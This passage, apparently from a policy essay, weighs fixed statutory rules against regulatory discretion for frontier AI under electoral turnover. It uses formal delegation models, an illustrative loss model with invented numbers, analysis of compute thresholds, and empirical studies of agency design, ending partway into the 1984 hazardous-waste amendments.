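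Kaplow argued that a rule costs more to write than a standard because somebody has to work out the details in advance, but less to apply because companies and courts don't have to work them out case by case. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and varies little.

By that test, frontier AI looks better suited to standards. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, and each year's models differ from the last. But standards look less suitable if an election can replace the official who interprets them. "Reasonable care" could mean months of testing under one attorney general and a signed form under the next. Judges change more slowly, but they have to wait for a case, which may come only after a disaster.

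### How much discretion to give

Epstein and O'Halloran's model treats discretion as a matter of degree. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, present a recent version. Congress and an agency each prefer some strength of regulation, and each loses the square of the distance between that and the actual outcome. The outcome is the chosen policy plus a shock, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −R and R. Congress has to legislate before the shock arrives, while the agency can see it. Congress therefore sets a starting policy and a limit, d, on how far the agency can move from it. Without lobbying, the best limit is

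d = R − (the distance between what Congress and the agency prefer).

Congress should give an agency more discretion when uncertainty is greater, and less when the two disagree more. Suppose R is 3 and the agency wants regulation one unit laxer than Congress does. The best limit lets the agency move up to 2 units from the starting policy in either direction. To get the outcomes it prefers, the agency would choose policies anywhere from 4 units below the starting policy to 2 above it, so the limit constrains it only at the lax end and works as a floor. If the disagreement reaches 3 units, Congress should allow no discretion and fix the policy itself.

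Groll and O'Halloran then add an industry that wants no regulation. Resisting lobbying is a burden for the agency, so the threat alone can make it give way before the industry has spent anything. Congress does best with an agency slightly stricter than itself, to offset this pressure. But the industry can also offer campaign contributions to Congress. Congress then chooses a starting policy that is λ (lambda) times the one it would choose on the merits, where λ is the weight it puts on policy rather than contributions. If λ is 0.7, the statute starts out 30 percent weaker. Writing a decision into statute therefore doesn't protect it from lobbyists, because they can go to Congress instead.

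### Delegation when the legislature is stuck

In that model Congress decides only once. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, consider legislators who have to live with a statute while the world changes. A new statute needs the consent of a left-wing and a right-wing legislator, who represent the supermajorities required to pass American laws. Between two periods, an outside change shifts the results of the existing policy left or right by γ (gamma), with equal probability. Everybody can see the direction of the shift, and the agency knows no more than the legislators.

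Each legislator dislikes large swings, so all of them would be better off if they could agree beforehand to correct for the change. But they can't keep such an agreement. If results move to the right, the right-wing legislator is pleased and blocks the correction, and the left-wing legislator does the same if results move to the left. They can instead hand the decision to an agency in advance. The agency then makes the correction, and whoever wants to stop it can't get a supermajority, the same requirement that causes gridlock in the legislature.

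In the paper's numerical example, the left-wing legislator wants an outcome of 0, the right-wing legislator wants 2, the existing statute produces 1.5, and γ is 0.5. If the statute stays, the left-wing legislator loses 1.5² in the first period and then either 2² or 1², for an expected total of 4.75. An agency that produced 1.54 in both periods would lead to about the same total loss. The left-wing legislator will therefore accept an agency slightly further from their own view than the statute is, in return for steady results. A similar calculation for the right-wing legislator gives a lower limit of 1.39, so both will delegate to any agency whose preferred outcome is between 1.39 and 1.54.

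That range is narrow, and it assumes that the agency's preferences never change. Suppose instead, in an extension that is not in the paper, that an election moves the agency's preferred outcome by v in either direction in the second period. Delegation then adds v² to each legislator's expected loss, while the fixed statute adds γ². An agency centred on the existing policy is therefore worth having only if v is smaller than γ, meaning that politics shifts less than technology does. Federal AI policy went from President Biden's mandatory reporting to President Trump's voluntary framework in under three years, so v is probably not small.

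In this model, change always pleases one side. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* instead assumes that a policy will probably become less suitable as the world changes. If a rule no longer suits either side, both have a reason to amend it, and gridlock should be less of an obstacle.

### An illustrative model

A simple model with invented numbers can compare the danger of a fixed rule becoming outdated with the danger of a bad regulator. The model measures the public's loss as the square of the distance between the policy in force and the safe policy, whereas De Figueiredo's games measured a programme's value to the group that created it.

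Loss is the squared distance between actual policy and the safe policy. A fixed rule starts at the safe policy, and its expected loss in year t is s·t, where s is the speed of rule obsolescence. This loss grows linearly if the safe policy wanders unpredictably. Under discretion, a hostile regulator holds office with probability p and sets policy b units away from the safe one. Otherwise a friendly regulator keeps policy exactly right, so the expected loss is p·b² a year. The rule has the lower expected loss each year until t = p·b²/s. Its total expected loss since enactment is s·t²/2, which stays below the total under discretion for twice as long.

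With p = 0.4, b = 2 and s = 0.4, discretion loses 1.6 a year. The rule loses less than that in each of the first four years, and its total loss stays below discretion's for eight years.

| Assumptions | Years for which the rule is better each year | Years for which it is better in total |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.4, b = 2, s = 0.4 | 4 | 8 |
| Technology changes faster (s = 0.8) | 2 | 4 |
| Much faster (s = 1.6) | 1 | 2 |
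| Hostile regulator less likely (p = 0.2) | 2 | 4 |
| Hostile regulator more extreme (b = 3) | 9 | 18 |

Doubling the speed at which the rule becomes obsolete halves its useful life. Because b is squared, how extreme a hostile regulator is matters more than the chance of getting one. If the safe policy moves steadily in one direction instead of wandering, the rule's loss grows with the square of time. A rule that matched discretion's loss in year four would then lose 6.4 in year eight instead of 3.2.

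Eight years is also the longest that legislators can wait between revisions. If they reset the rule to the safe policy every T years, its average loss is s·T/2, which is below 1.6 as long as T is less than eight. The EU amended its AI Act after two years, but a gridlocked Congress could take much longer.

### If the authors are wrong, or the harm is permanent

The model optimistically assumes that legislators start with the right rule. If they make an honest mistake of one unit, the rule loses 1 + 0.4t, and its yearly loss stays below that of discretion for only a year and a half. If they are off by about 1.3 units or more, the rule is never better than discretion.

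A fixed rule does worse than discretion if the less careful party or the industry writes it. The rule would then be 2 units off from the start and lose at least 4 a year, against 1.6 under discretion. If the chance of this is q, the expected loss from the rule is q·b² + s·t, so the rule starts out better only if q is smaller than p. If the hostile side is as likely to write the statute as to run the agency later, a fixed rule is never better than discretion.

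The value of q may often be lower, because a federal statute usually needs votes from both parties, while an agency head can act without them. But legislators who want to bind their successors generally believe their own q is zero, and their opponents believe the same about themselves.

A hostile administration can also choose not to enforce a fixed rule. If half of hostile regulators ignore the rule completely, it protects better than discretion each year for two and a half years instead of four.

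The risk of irreversible harm can favour either fixed rules or discretion. Suppose that any policy more than 1.5 units too lax leads to a permanent catastrophe. A hostile regulator who sets policy 2 units too lax passes that threshold immediately. If each four-year term has a 40 percent chance of bringing in such a regulator, the chance of catastrophe under discretion is 40 percent after one term and 64 percent after two. If the safe policy moves by normally distributed steps, the chance under a fixed rule is about 24 percent after four years and 40 percent after eight. If the threshold is 2.5 units instead, the hostile regulator never reaches it, but the fixed rule, which nobody corrects, has a 5 percent chance of doing so within four years and a 16 percent chance within eight. The case for a fixed rule is therefore strong when a bad regulator could cause the catastrophe alone, and weak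 when the more likely cause is something nobody foresaw.

A statute can also set a fixed floor that the regulator may tighten but never loosen. A hostile regulator leaves the floor where it is, and a friendly one raises it whenever it has become too lax. If the floor becomes too lax and too strict equally often, this combination works better than full discretion each year for nearly six years. If the floor only becomes too lax, it works better each year for ten years. In both cases it also works better than the fixed rule alone. It offers little protection against a regulator who tightens the rules for bad reasons, or against a floor that makes companies run useless tests.

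### How quickly AI rules age

Thresholds based on training computation probably become outdated faster than anything else in AI law. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, put improvements in algorithmic efficiency at around 400 percent a year. If that means the same capability takes a quarter or a fifth as much computation each year, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with 10^25 operations after 17 to 20 months, and with less than a sixtieth of the original computation after three years. These estimates are rough because Ball's figure is a round number from April 2025.

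Developers have also improved capability outside the initial training run. In mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan thought that the computation a model uses while answering a question was likely to contribute as much to frontier capability as training computation. The o3-mini model matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 appeared. Post-training, which adjusts a model after it has learned to predict text, once took about 1 percent of training computation, but by mid-2025 it took an estimated 10 to 20 percent. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, an earlier model from the same company. A threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable GPT-5.

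Thresholds can also become too strict. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold legislators set today, and critics of SB 1047 pointed out that ordinary models would eventually do the same as computation became cheaper. The bill's sponsors responded by limiting it to models that also cost at least $100 million to train.

Future systems may be even harder to measure against a fixed threshold. If a model keeps learning after its release, the law has to specify whether every later use counts as training. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, a dangerous successor could fall below the threshold. Dozens of small models working together could also fall below it.

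Turning this into a value of s requires a guess about harm, because nobody has measured how much damage a wrong threshold does. Suppose a threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten does as much damage in a year as a hostile regulator, whose annual damage is 4 in the illustrative model. If the threshold becomes that wrong in about 18 months, s is roughly 2.7, and the rule is better than discretion for only seven months. If the same error does a tenth of the damage, the rule is better for six years.

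Other duties become outdated much more slowly. A duty to report serious accidents, or a protection for employees who warn the government, will probably make sense for as long as companies develop AI. With s at 0.05, a fixed rule is better than discretion in each of the first 32 years. Legislators who protect a reporting duty and a computation threshold equally from revision are therefore probably making a mistake with one of them.

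### Regulating companies instead of models

One response is to use a trigger that goes out of date more slowly, such as company research spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan favour. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They argue that the list of frontier companies changes more slowly than the models do, and that non-specialist legislators can keep track of it.

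A law aimed at companies can also cover dangers that do not come from any one model, such as the theft of an algorithmic secret or sabotage by an employee. It can avoid defining a "new model", which is difficult when developers update their models all the time. A company might instead have to disclose regularly any major new capability it has found and the precautions it has taken. Legislators could keep the same wording for years, even as the content of the disclosures changed.

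Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Their answer is weaker if dangerous capabilities spread to companies far behind the frontier. They think entity-based regulation would still be necessary then but might not be enough, and they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. A fixed spending threshold would also become outdated if spending keeps rising, although legislators would probably have to revise it less often than a computation threshold.

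The proposal specifies whom the law covers but leaves open what it requires, which could range from simple disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants. Congress could attach either a fixed duty or a discretionary licensing power to the same $1 billion threshold, but a hostile administration could weaken the licensing power much more easily.

### Acting before anyone knows the right rule

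Waiting until the right rule is clear is also risky. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes a race between policymakers learning how to regulate the technology and an industry gaining political power. Much of the harm from a new technology becomes visible only after people use it widely. By then the industry may have enough money, jobs and public sympathy to block regulation. As a warning, he cites the crypto industry, which became the largest political contributor of the 2024 American election cycle.

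In the illustrative model, the race raises p over time, since an industry that can capture regulators makes a hostile regulator more likely. If p starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.05 a year, the fixed rule is better each year for eight years instead of four. But Callander doesn't recommend fixing the rules early, because he thinks nobody yet knows what they should be. He suggests giving authority to an independent agency while the industry is still weak, and relying on the legislature's supermajority requirements to protect it. He also suggests limiting the industry's political strength directly, for example by keeping the firms with the most money separate from the firms with the most jobs.

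An agency protected from Congress may still be vulnerable to the president. If a new president can replace its leaders at will, the new leaders inherit the powers that the Senate's supermajority requirements keep in place.

Winter and Bullock also want governments to prepare early, an approach they call "radical optionality". Bullock (2026), writing for himself, describes it as avoiding heavy regulation now while building the ability to regulate competently later. Governments would protect whistleblowers, hire experts, develop ways to test models and require companies to report information. *Radical Optionality* also calls for definitions that officials can update faster than those "baked into statutes". Winter and Bullock assume that the benefits of very advanced AI will probably outweigh its risks, that nobody knows when or how it will arrive, and that regulatory capacity takes a long time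 to build.

People who want strict rules now may reply that Bullock's plan does too little. He accepts that their position is reasonable if they are confident that the safety benefits outweigh the harm from slower innovation, but thinks they should still prefer his plan to the status quo. Libertarians fear that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock concedes that he can't promise officials will never abuse these powers, but argues that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may be glad to have a competent regulator.

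The objection from electoral turnover seems more serious than either of these. An option has value only if its holder is willing to use it, and in the illustrative model there is a 40 percent chance each year that the regulator in office is not. A hostile administration also only has to stop hiring to lose expert staff. Bullock notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart, which shows how much this kind of capacity depends on the government in office. The reporting duties and whistleblower protections go out of date slowly and lose little by being fixed in statute, so a legislature could adopt that half of the plan as binding rules and leave the definitions flexible.

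### Whether AI needs its own regulator

The case for a dedicated AI agency is partly about expertise and partly about who can influence the regulator. When several agencies share authority, companies and activists can take their case to the friendliest one. Callander thinks a new agency is less open to capture, and asks how different finance might look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s instead of after it. A less ambitious reform would clearly assign AI to one existing agency.

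Ball has argued against a central regulator since at least 2024. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he imagines officials whose job is to prevent catastrophes that do not happen, and who need to show that they are useful. Meanwhile, parents start to teach their children with AI, and teachers' unions press politicians to do something. The regulator has no power over education, but it oversees the models, so it reviews their safety paperwork again and perhaps goes to court. Legislators reward it with more staff and a wider remit.

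SB 1047, still pending at the time, would have let its proposed regulator change the computation threshold for fine-tuned models (existing models that a developer has trained further). Ball thought officials could use this power to regulate almost any AI product in education or law. The danger he describes comes from discretion, including the kind of power to tighten rules that does better in the illustrative model. A statute could reduce that danger by fixing which harms the agency may consider.

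A reader of the essay replied that without such an agency, legislators would panic after the first AI scandal and pass a broader and worse law. That seems plausible, although a scandal could just as easily lead them to expand an existing agency.

In his 2025 paper, Ball adds that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies would all lobby a central AI regulator to protect their own work, and that elected politicians should settle such disputes openly. He also doubts that Congress would pay for the agency, because the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips lacks money and modern computers even though both parties support its work. He would let government-approved private bodies compete to certify developers who opt in, and would protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. His proposal includes safeguards against these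 bodies competing by lowering their standards, but government officials would still authorise and oversee them, so the next administration could approve laxer ones.

### Successors who learn the procedures

A fixed procedure can also help a hostile successor. Peterson (2026) makes this argument in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, which concerns governments' own use of AI, not their regulation of developers. An agency that uses a language model to help decide cases needs stable criteria, thresholds and records so that courts and auditors can check the results. Those features make open abuse easier to detect, but they also let a later government submit draft after draft until an abusive decision passes. Peterson calls the boundary between what passes and what gets flagged the "alignment surface".

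In his model, the chance that an autocratic successor breaks democratic constraints is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)·e^(−μ).

F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds, and it falls as procedures become more codified. The other term, μ (mu), measures how easily the successor can find abuses that pass review. It rises with codification and with how widely the government uses AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that F₀ = 0.6(1 − c)² and μ = 0.5c, where c measures codification from 0 to 1. With no codification, the successor succeeds 60 percent of the time. The chance falls to 33 percent when c is about 0.62, then rises to 39 percent at full codification. The turning point depends on the assumption that each further step in codification does less to prevent open abuse, and Peterson doesn't test any of this against data.

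He recommends limiting how many drafts political leaders can submit for review, keeping the reviewers separate from the officials who carry out decisions, and making appeals faster. He doesn't conclude that governments should avoid codified procedures. AI developers could similarly exploit a fixed safety test by training models to pass it. A statute could require testing and let evaluators change the questions, but a hostile administration could then appoint evaluators who ask easy ones.

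## Statistical studies and experiments on agency design

Political scientists have looked for these motives in federal statutes, state health laws, the charters of several hundred agencies and contracts for French car parks. They have fairly good evidence that legislators allow less discretion when an opponent runs the executive. There is less evidence, most of it more recent, that legislators do so because they expect to lose power themselves. Bolton and Thrower (2015) say testing has been slow because discretion is hard to measure, and the available measures can give different results for the same law.

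### Scoring discretion in federal laws

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, asked whether Congress gives the executive less discretion under divided government. They scored 257 important federal laws from 1947 to 1992, using summaries in Congressional Quarterly, a publication that covers Congress. For each law they calculated r, the share of major provisions that delegate authority to the executive. They then checked for 14 types of constraint, such as time limits, spending limits, public hearings and rights of appeal. If a law contains k of the 14 types, its discretion score is

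d = r × (1 − k/14).

Suppose a law has 40 major provisions, 20 of which delegate authority, and contains seven types of constraint. Then r is 0.5 and d is 0.25. A law that delegates nothing scores 0, and one that delegates in every provision without constraint scores 1. The average score was 0.18.

Divided government lowered the score by 0.04, after adjusting for the committee that handled the bill and the complexity of the subject. That is about a fifth of the average score, or roughly two fewer provisions that leave the executive free to decide in a law of average length (45 major provisions). Congress also delegated more on subjects where its committees held more hearings, which Epstein and O'Halloran treat as a sign of technical complexity. If AI follows this pattern, even a hostile Congress would give the executive more discretion over it than over most subjects.

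The estimate depends heavily on when government was divided. Discretion was high in the 1960s, when Democrats held both branches for most of the decade, and low in the divided 1980s. The regressions don't control for the period, so a general loss of trust in the executive after Watergate could explain part of the result. Two exceptions fit that explanation. An opposition Congress gave President Nixon considerable discretion in his first term, and a Congress run by President Carter's own party gave him little.

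The scores are also rough. Epstein and O'Halloran acknowledge in *Delegating Powers* that they had to rely partly on individual judgment. They gave 25 laws a score of zero, including the Internal Revenue Code of 1954, although the Treasury writes extensive regulations under the tax code. *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?* used text searches and records of agencies' regulatory activity for major laws from 1947 to 2016, and found delegation in more than 99 percent of them. A zero therefore probably means that the summary mentioned no delegation. Lavertu (2013), who used the same data, called the measure imperfect but by far the best available for comparing Congress's behaviour across many subjects.

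Later federal laws follow the same pattern. Farhang (2021) found that Congress, in an era of polarised parties and divided government, has increasingly chosen designs that limit the power of presidents and agencies. It has also written more detailed rules when it relies on lawsuits and courts to supplement or replace an agency. This makes sense if legislators distrust the executive, because a judge can more easily apply a detailed duty without an agency's help.

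Volden's *Delegating Power to Bureaucracies* (2002) examined why state legislatures gave advisory and policy-making powers to the agencies that ran Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash welfare programme, between 1935 and 1996. It found no general link between delegation and unified government, in which one party controls both the legislature and the executive. Legislatures also delegated under divided government, but they chose different procedures and gave out different powers of appointment. One welfare programme may not be typical, but something similar may happen in Congress, since Wikisum's *Epstein and O'Halloran* reports that divided government shifts delegation towards independent agencies. Legislators who distrust the executive can apparently change who receives discretion as well as how much they grant.

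### Counting words in Medicaid laws

The American states allow a comparison that Congress does not, because many state legislatures face the same problem at once under different institutions. Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001), in *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*, compared state laws on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Costs were rising in every state, and a federal health reform had just failed. The researchers counted the words that 48 states added to their Medicaid laws in 1995 and 1996, excluding spending bills. The average was 24,681, but South Dakota added 216 and California 277,496.

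They treat a longer law as leaving an agency less discretion. Two laws on managed care, in which patients use an organised network of doctors, show why. Alaska used just over 600 words to tell its health department to set up at least two pilot projects, and left most of the choices to the department. Massachusetts used more than 3,000 words for a similar programme, specifying who must enrol, when officials could refuse someone and how they should notify patients.

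Huber and his co-authors expected laws to contain more words when one party controlled both chambers of the legislature and the governor belonged to the other, but only if legislators had the time and skill to write detailed laws. They used legislators' pay as a rough measure of both. They expected fewer extra words if the legislature could veto an agency's rules, and fewer when each party controlled one chamber, since the governor's allies would resist detailed laws. Their main regression covers 38 states and excludes the South, where party labels were a worse guide to policy differences. The figures below come from its coefficients and compare each situation with unified government.

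| Legislators' annual pay | Both chambers oppose the governor | The same, with a veto over agency rules | The parties split the chambers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2,400 fewer words | 27,900 fewer | 14,900 fewer |
| $30,000 | 42,600 more | 17,100 more | 4,700 fewer |
| $50,000 | 87,600 more | 62,100 more | 5,500 more |

The pattern fits the theory, but the reduction of 27,900 words in the top row is hard to believe. It is more than the average state wrote in total, which suggests that a straight line fits badly where pay is low. The researchers found no support for their argument within the southern states. Some laws may also be longer simply because they do more, although the regression accounts for differences in Medicaid spending. The results hardly changed when the researchers accounted for recent changes in party control.

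Legislatures that opposed the governor wrote less into law if they had a veto over agency rules. But if a policy's opponents win the legislature, they gain the veto, just as they gain the budget power in Horn and Shepsle's argument.

Huber and Shipan (2002), in *The Design of Laws Across Parliamentary Systems*, extended the comparison to 19 parliamentary democracies. These countries had no programme like Medicaid to serve as a common subject. Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan* reports that the researchers used labour laws instead and found a similar pattern. In their earlier article, Huber and his co-authors had suggested that unstable cabinets would be less able to write detailed laws. If so, frequent changes of government could make ministers keener to bind their successors but less able to do so.

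Computers can now analyze far more law than researchers could code by hand. *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* used the grammar of each sentence to identify legally relevant provisions and the officials they apply to. In the American states, laws became more detailed after civil service reforms gave agencies more independence. Legislators seem to have replaced control over staff with written instructions, as the theory of bureaucratic drift predicts. But these reforms often came with a larger and busier government, which would also need longer laws. The same method showed more delegation to governors under unified government.

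### Present and future opponents

Most of these results have two possible explanations. A legislature may write a detailed law because an opponent runs the executive now or because one may run it later, and either motive can produce the same text.

A simple equation shows why a regression on divided government cannot separate them. Let N equal 1 if an opponent holds the executive today and 0 otherwise, and let F be the chance that an opponent holds it later. Suppose discretion is

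d = a − b·N − c·F,

where b measures the response to a present opponent and c the response to a future one. A study that leaves F out will estimate the effect of divided government as a drop of b + c·k, where k is how much higher F is when an opponent already holds office. With an invented k of 0.2, Epstein and O'Halloran's estimate of 0.04 fits b = 0.04 and c = 0, meaning that only present opponents matter. It fits b = 0 and c = 0.2 equally well, and then only future opponents matter. Late in a president's second term k could even be negative, and the estimate would then hide part of the response to a present opponent.

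The difference affects what legislators will do when their own party holds the executive. If they limit discretion only to constrain current opponents, a party that wins both branches will give its own officials wide discretion and leave the policy open to change after the next election. The difference does not affect what a law does once it passes, since a threshold written to constrain the current president also binds the next one.

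Huber and colleagues tested the second motive by adding an index of party competition to their regression, then trying the size of the legislative majority, the number of recent changes in party control and the governor's prospects of staying in power. None had a statistically significant effect. This is some evidence against a strong link, but with 38 states and a single two-year session, the test could easily have missed a real effect. They estimate that a rise of 0.1 in the competition index, which can range from 0.5 to 1, goes with about 6,100 extra words, a quarter of the average state's total. The true figure could be anywhere from roughly 6,000 fewer words to 18,000 more.

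The index is also a poor test of the later version of the theory. De Figueiredo expects only the weaker side in a lopsided contest to insulate its policies, but a competition index gives a lopsided state the same low score whichever side is in office. A better measure would be whether the majority that passed a law was usually out of power.

### Legislators who know they may leave

Term limits offer a cleaner comparison because they make departure certain for individual legislators without changing who runs the executive. Voters imposed most of them through ballot initiatives in the 1990s, so legislators did not choose them to suit their own plans. Huber and his co-authors could not use them properly because limits had begun to remove members in only two of the states they studied. *Constraining Bureaucrats Today Knowing You'll Be Gone Tomorrow* later found that legislatures with term limits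 write laws that give agencies less discretion. The proposed explanation is that members who will not be there to monitor an agency try to settle its instructions before they leave.

This is better evidence for the future motive, partly because term limits also make legislatures less experienced, which should make detailed laws harder to write. But a legislator who must leave may well hand the seat to an ally, so the finding concerns lost supervision more than a hostile successor. States that adopted term limits may also have differed from others in how much they distrusted government.

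Another test comes from California, where a new redistricting commission released its first maps in the summer of 2011 and made some state senate seats more competitive. *Do Electorally-Vulnerable Legislators Prefer to Grant More or Less Statutory Discretion?* compared the bills that senators introduced before and after the release. Senators whose seats became more competitive proposed granting less discretion in the election year. Jerry Brown was governor throughout, so the arrival of an opposing governor cannot explain the change.

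Other motives can explain the result. A senator in a close race may want a specific promise to show voters, and introducing a bill carries little risk when few people expect it to pass. The Democrats also had a secure majority, so a senator could lose their seat without the party losing control. The result covers one chamber in one two-year session.

### An experiment on state legislators and staff

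Vakilifathi (2021), in *Strategic Delegation?*, tested the future motive by asking state legislators and legislative staff how they would set up a government programme. In this within-subject experiment, the same people answered with and without the prospect of electoral uncertainty, so differences in party, experience or temperament between respondents cannot explain a change in their answers. Respondents could choose among four insulation strategies.

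*Strategic Delegation?* reports that respondents were more likely to give the programme to an independent agency, and more likely to divide it among several agencies that would run it jointly, once they had to consider electoral uncertainty. Both choices make it harder for a new administration to take over a programme. An independent agency does not answer directly to the executive, and dividing a programme means there are more agencies to win over.

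This finding supports the theory that expected turnover causes insulation. It gives much weaker support to the claim that officials therefore prefer fixed rules, because an independent agency may have a great deal of discretion. An AI bill that gave testing to an independent commission and let it choose every test would fit the finding as well as a bill that specified the tests.

The respondents did not have to find votes, satisfy lobbyists or run the agency afterwards. People who see two versions of a question can also guess what the researcher expects, and some adjust their answers to fit. The comparison shows how a legislature's uncertainty affects choices, but not whether a party with a 20 percent chance of winning behaves differently from one with a 50 percent chance, which is where de Figueiredo disagrees with Moe.

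### Independent agencies and the item veto

Experiments leave out some of the bargaining involved in creating real agencies. Lewis (2003), in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*, studied federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He measured an agency's insulation by features such as location outside the cabinet departments, control by a board, fixed terms for board members and limits on whom a president may appoint. Congress was more likely to insulate new agencies under divided government. Agencies presidents created by executive action were less insulated than those created by statute.

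The second finding is relevant to AI testing offices created by order of a president or a cabinet secretary. Their founders have little reason to protect them from presidential control and limited legal means to do so. The first finding has the same weakness as the research on discretion, since a Congress facing a hostile president also has reason to worry about future ones. Lewis took his list of agencies from a government directory, so his data may miss some small or short-lived ones.

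Wood and Bohte (2004), in *Political Transaction Costs and the Politics of Administrative Design*, tested a theory closer to Moe's. They proposed that the coalition behind a new agency designs it to make later changes harder, and they compared the founding statutes of federal agencies over about a century. Conflict between the branches and political turnover both helped to explain the designs. The long sample gives more variation than the postwar period alone, but the meaning of a board or a fixed term changed considerably between the 1880s and the 1980s.

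De Figueiredo tested his own theory on state budgets in *Budget Institutions and Political Insulation* (2003). The item veto lets a governor strike individual spending items from a budget and sign the rest. Legislatures lose power by adopting it, so he asked why they would. He found that fiscal conservatives tended to adopt it when they controlled the legislature but expected to lose control. They could not fix future budgets by statute, but they could give future governors a way to cut them. This is unusually direct evidence that the prospect of losing power motivates such choices, because a majority that expected to stay in power would have had little reason to weaken its own institution. However, he inferred both fiscal views and expectations from past party strength, and most states adopted the veto only once.

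*Delegation in the Regulatory State* (Gilardi, 2008) compared the independence of European regulators across 17 countries and seven sectors. It scored independence from 0 to 1, using the legal rules on an agency's head and board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its powers. Governments gave regulators more independence when they needed to convince others that a policy would last, and when they wanted to bind their successors. They gave less where political institutions already made policy hard to change. Governments also copied one another, so imitation may explain an agency's independence as much as calculation does.

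Gilardi's score measures independence in law, and a minister may still influence a formally independent regulator through informal contact or the choice of its next chair. Unlike a word count, the score also does not measure how detailed a statute is. An AI commission with fixed terms, its own income and a one-sentence mandate would score high, even though almost everything would be left to its discretion. A 100-page statute enforced by a minister would score low while leaving the minister little to decide. A finding that turnover increases independence therefore does not show that it also makes statutes more detailed.

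### Rigid contracts and fear of accusation

Research on public contracts comes closer to measuring fixed rules. In *Rigidity of Public Contracts*, Moszoro, Spiller and Stolorz (2016) used software to compare publicly scrutinized contracts in regulated industries with contracts between private parties. The public contracts were longer and had more clauses setting rigid rules. They were also longer and more rigid where political competition was stronger and when elections were closer.

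*Political Contestability and Public Contract Rigidity* (Beuve, Moszoro and Saussier, 2019) found a similar pattern in French contracts for running car parks. Public authorities signed more rigid contracts than private clients did for the same kind of service, and the rigidity increased with political competition. Because the contracts all cover one ordinary business, differences in technical difficulty affect this comparison much less than they affect comparisons between laws.

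In these researchers' explanation, which has little to do with successors, detailed contracts protect officials from current critics. An official who uses discretion to help a contractor gives political rivals a chance to allege favouritism, even if the decision was sensible. With a detailed contract, the official can point to the clause and say that there was no choice. The danger from critics is greater when they have a realistic chance of winning the next election.

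This motive could also affect AI law. A Commerce Secretary may have a good technical reason to waive a test for a large developer, but opponents could easily present the waiver as a favour to a donor. A fixed duty with few exceptions protects the official from that charge. This theory and Moe's both predict more rigid texts under electoral competition, so rigidity alone cannot show that anybody meant to bind a later government. Car parks are much easier to specify in advance than the behaviour of future AI models, so an official who would accept a rigid parking contract might not accept an equally rigid safety test.

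### What happens after control changes

Insulating an agency has drawbacks for the politicians who do it, so it is worthwhile for them only if it works. Lewis (2002) found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that 62 percent of the federal agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997, and that political turnover was a main cause. In a 2004 article, he reported that agencies insulated from presidential control lasted longer than others. Some of that difference may come from selection, because a policy with strong support is more likely to get an insulated agency, and the same support would help the policy survive without one.

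Programmes can also end while the agency that runs them continues. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. It found that changes in the partisan make-up of Congress strongly affected whether a programme survived and how much it could spend. A programme was more vulnerable when the current Congress differed in partisan make-up from the one that created it. Veto points offer less protection to a programme that needs a new appropriation every year, such as AI testing by government staff, than to a duty on companies to publish their own tests.

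*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examined how long major federal laws lasted before Congress amended them, and found that political conditions both when a law passed and afterwards affected this duration. However, this measure does not show whether an amendment made a law better or worse. Congress might amend an AI law to remove its testing duty, or to replace a computation threshold that no longer covers the most dangerous models. Either change would count as the end of the original law, although the first would probably increase the expected loss from severe accidents and the second would reduce it.

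None of the studies of texts and agency structures measured AI safety either, and most measured no safety outcome at all.

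## What happened in other fields of risk regulation

Older fields of risk regulation have decades of records, which show what later governments did with a law and often whether it protected people. The five cases below cover hazardous waste, toxic air pollution, cancer-causing food additives, industrial chemicals and climate change. All five are famous, and people tend to write about laws that failed badly or lasted against the odds, and seldom about an agency that used its discretion well. Lead in petrol is one such neglected case. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a general power over fuel additives to remove most of the lead, and in 1985, under President Reagan, it ordered a final cut of about 90 percent. Congress did not write a ban into statute until 1990. Famous cases can therefore help explain how a design works or fails, but they are a poor guide to how often it does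 either.

### Hazardous waste and the automatic ban

Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act in 1976 and left most of its content to the EPA. The agency was slow to write the rules, and under Anne Gorsuch, Reagan's first EPA administrator, many legislators concluded that it did not want to write them. Gorsuch cut the agency's budget and resigned in March 1983 during a dispute with Congress over records on toxic waste sites. A jury later convicted the head of the waste programme, Rita Lavelle, of lying to Congress.

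Reagan signed the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments on November 8, 1984. By then the EPA was run by William Ruckelshaus, whom Congress trusted much more than Gorsuch. Legislators limited the agency's discretion after its worst leaders had left, which suggests that they were thinking about future leaders. But work on the bills had begun under Gorsuch, so her conduct may explain the text just as well.

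*The 1984 RCRA Amendments* describes many of the amendments' provisions as nearly indistinguishable from the regulations that the EPA was supposed to write afterwards. Porter (1986), who ran the agency's waste programme at the time, counted 72 deadlines, 58 of them within two and a half years. Some of the deadlines had an automatic fallback, known as a hammer.

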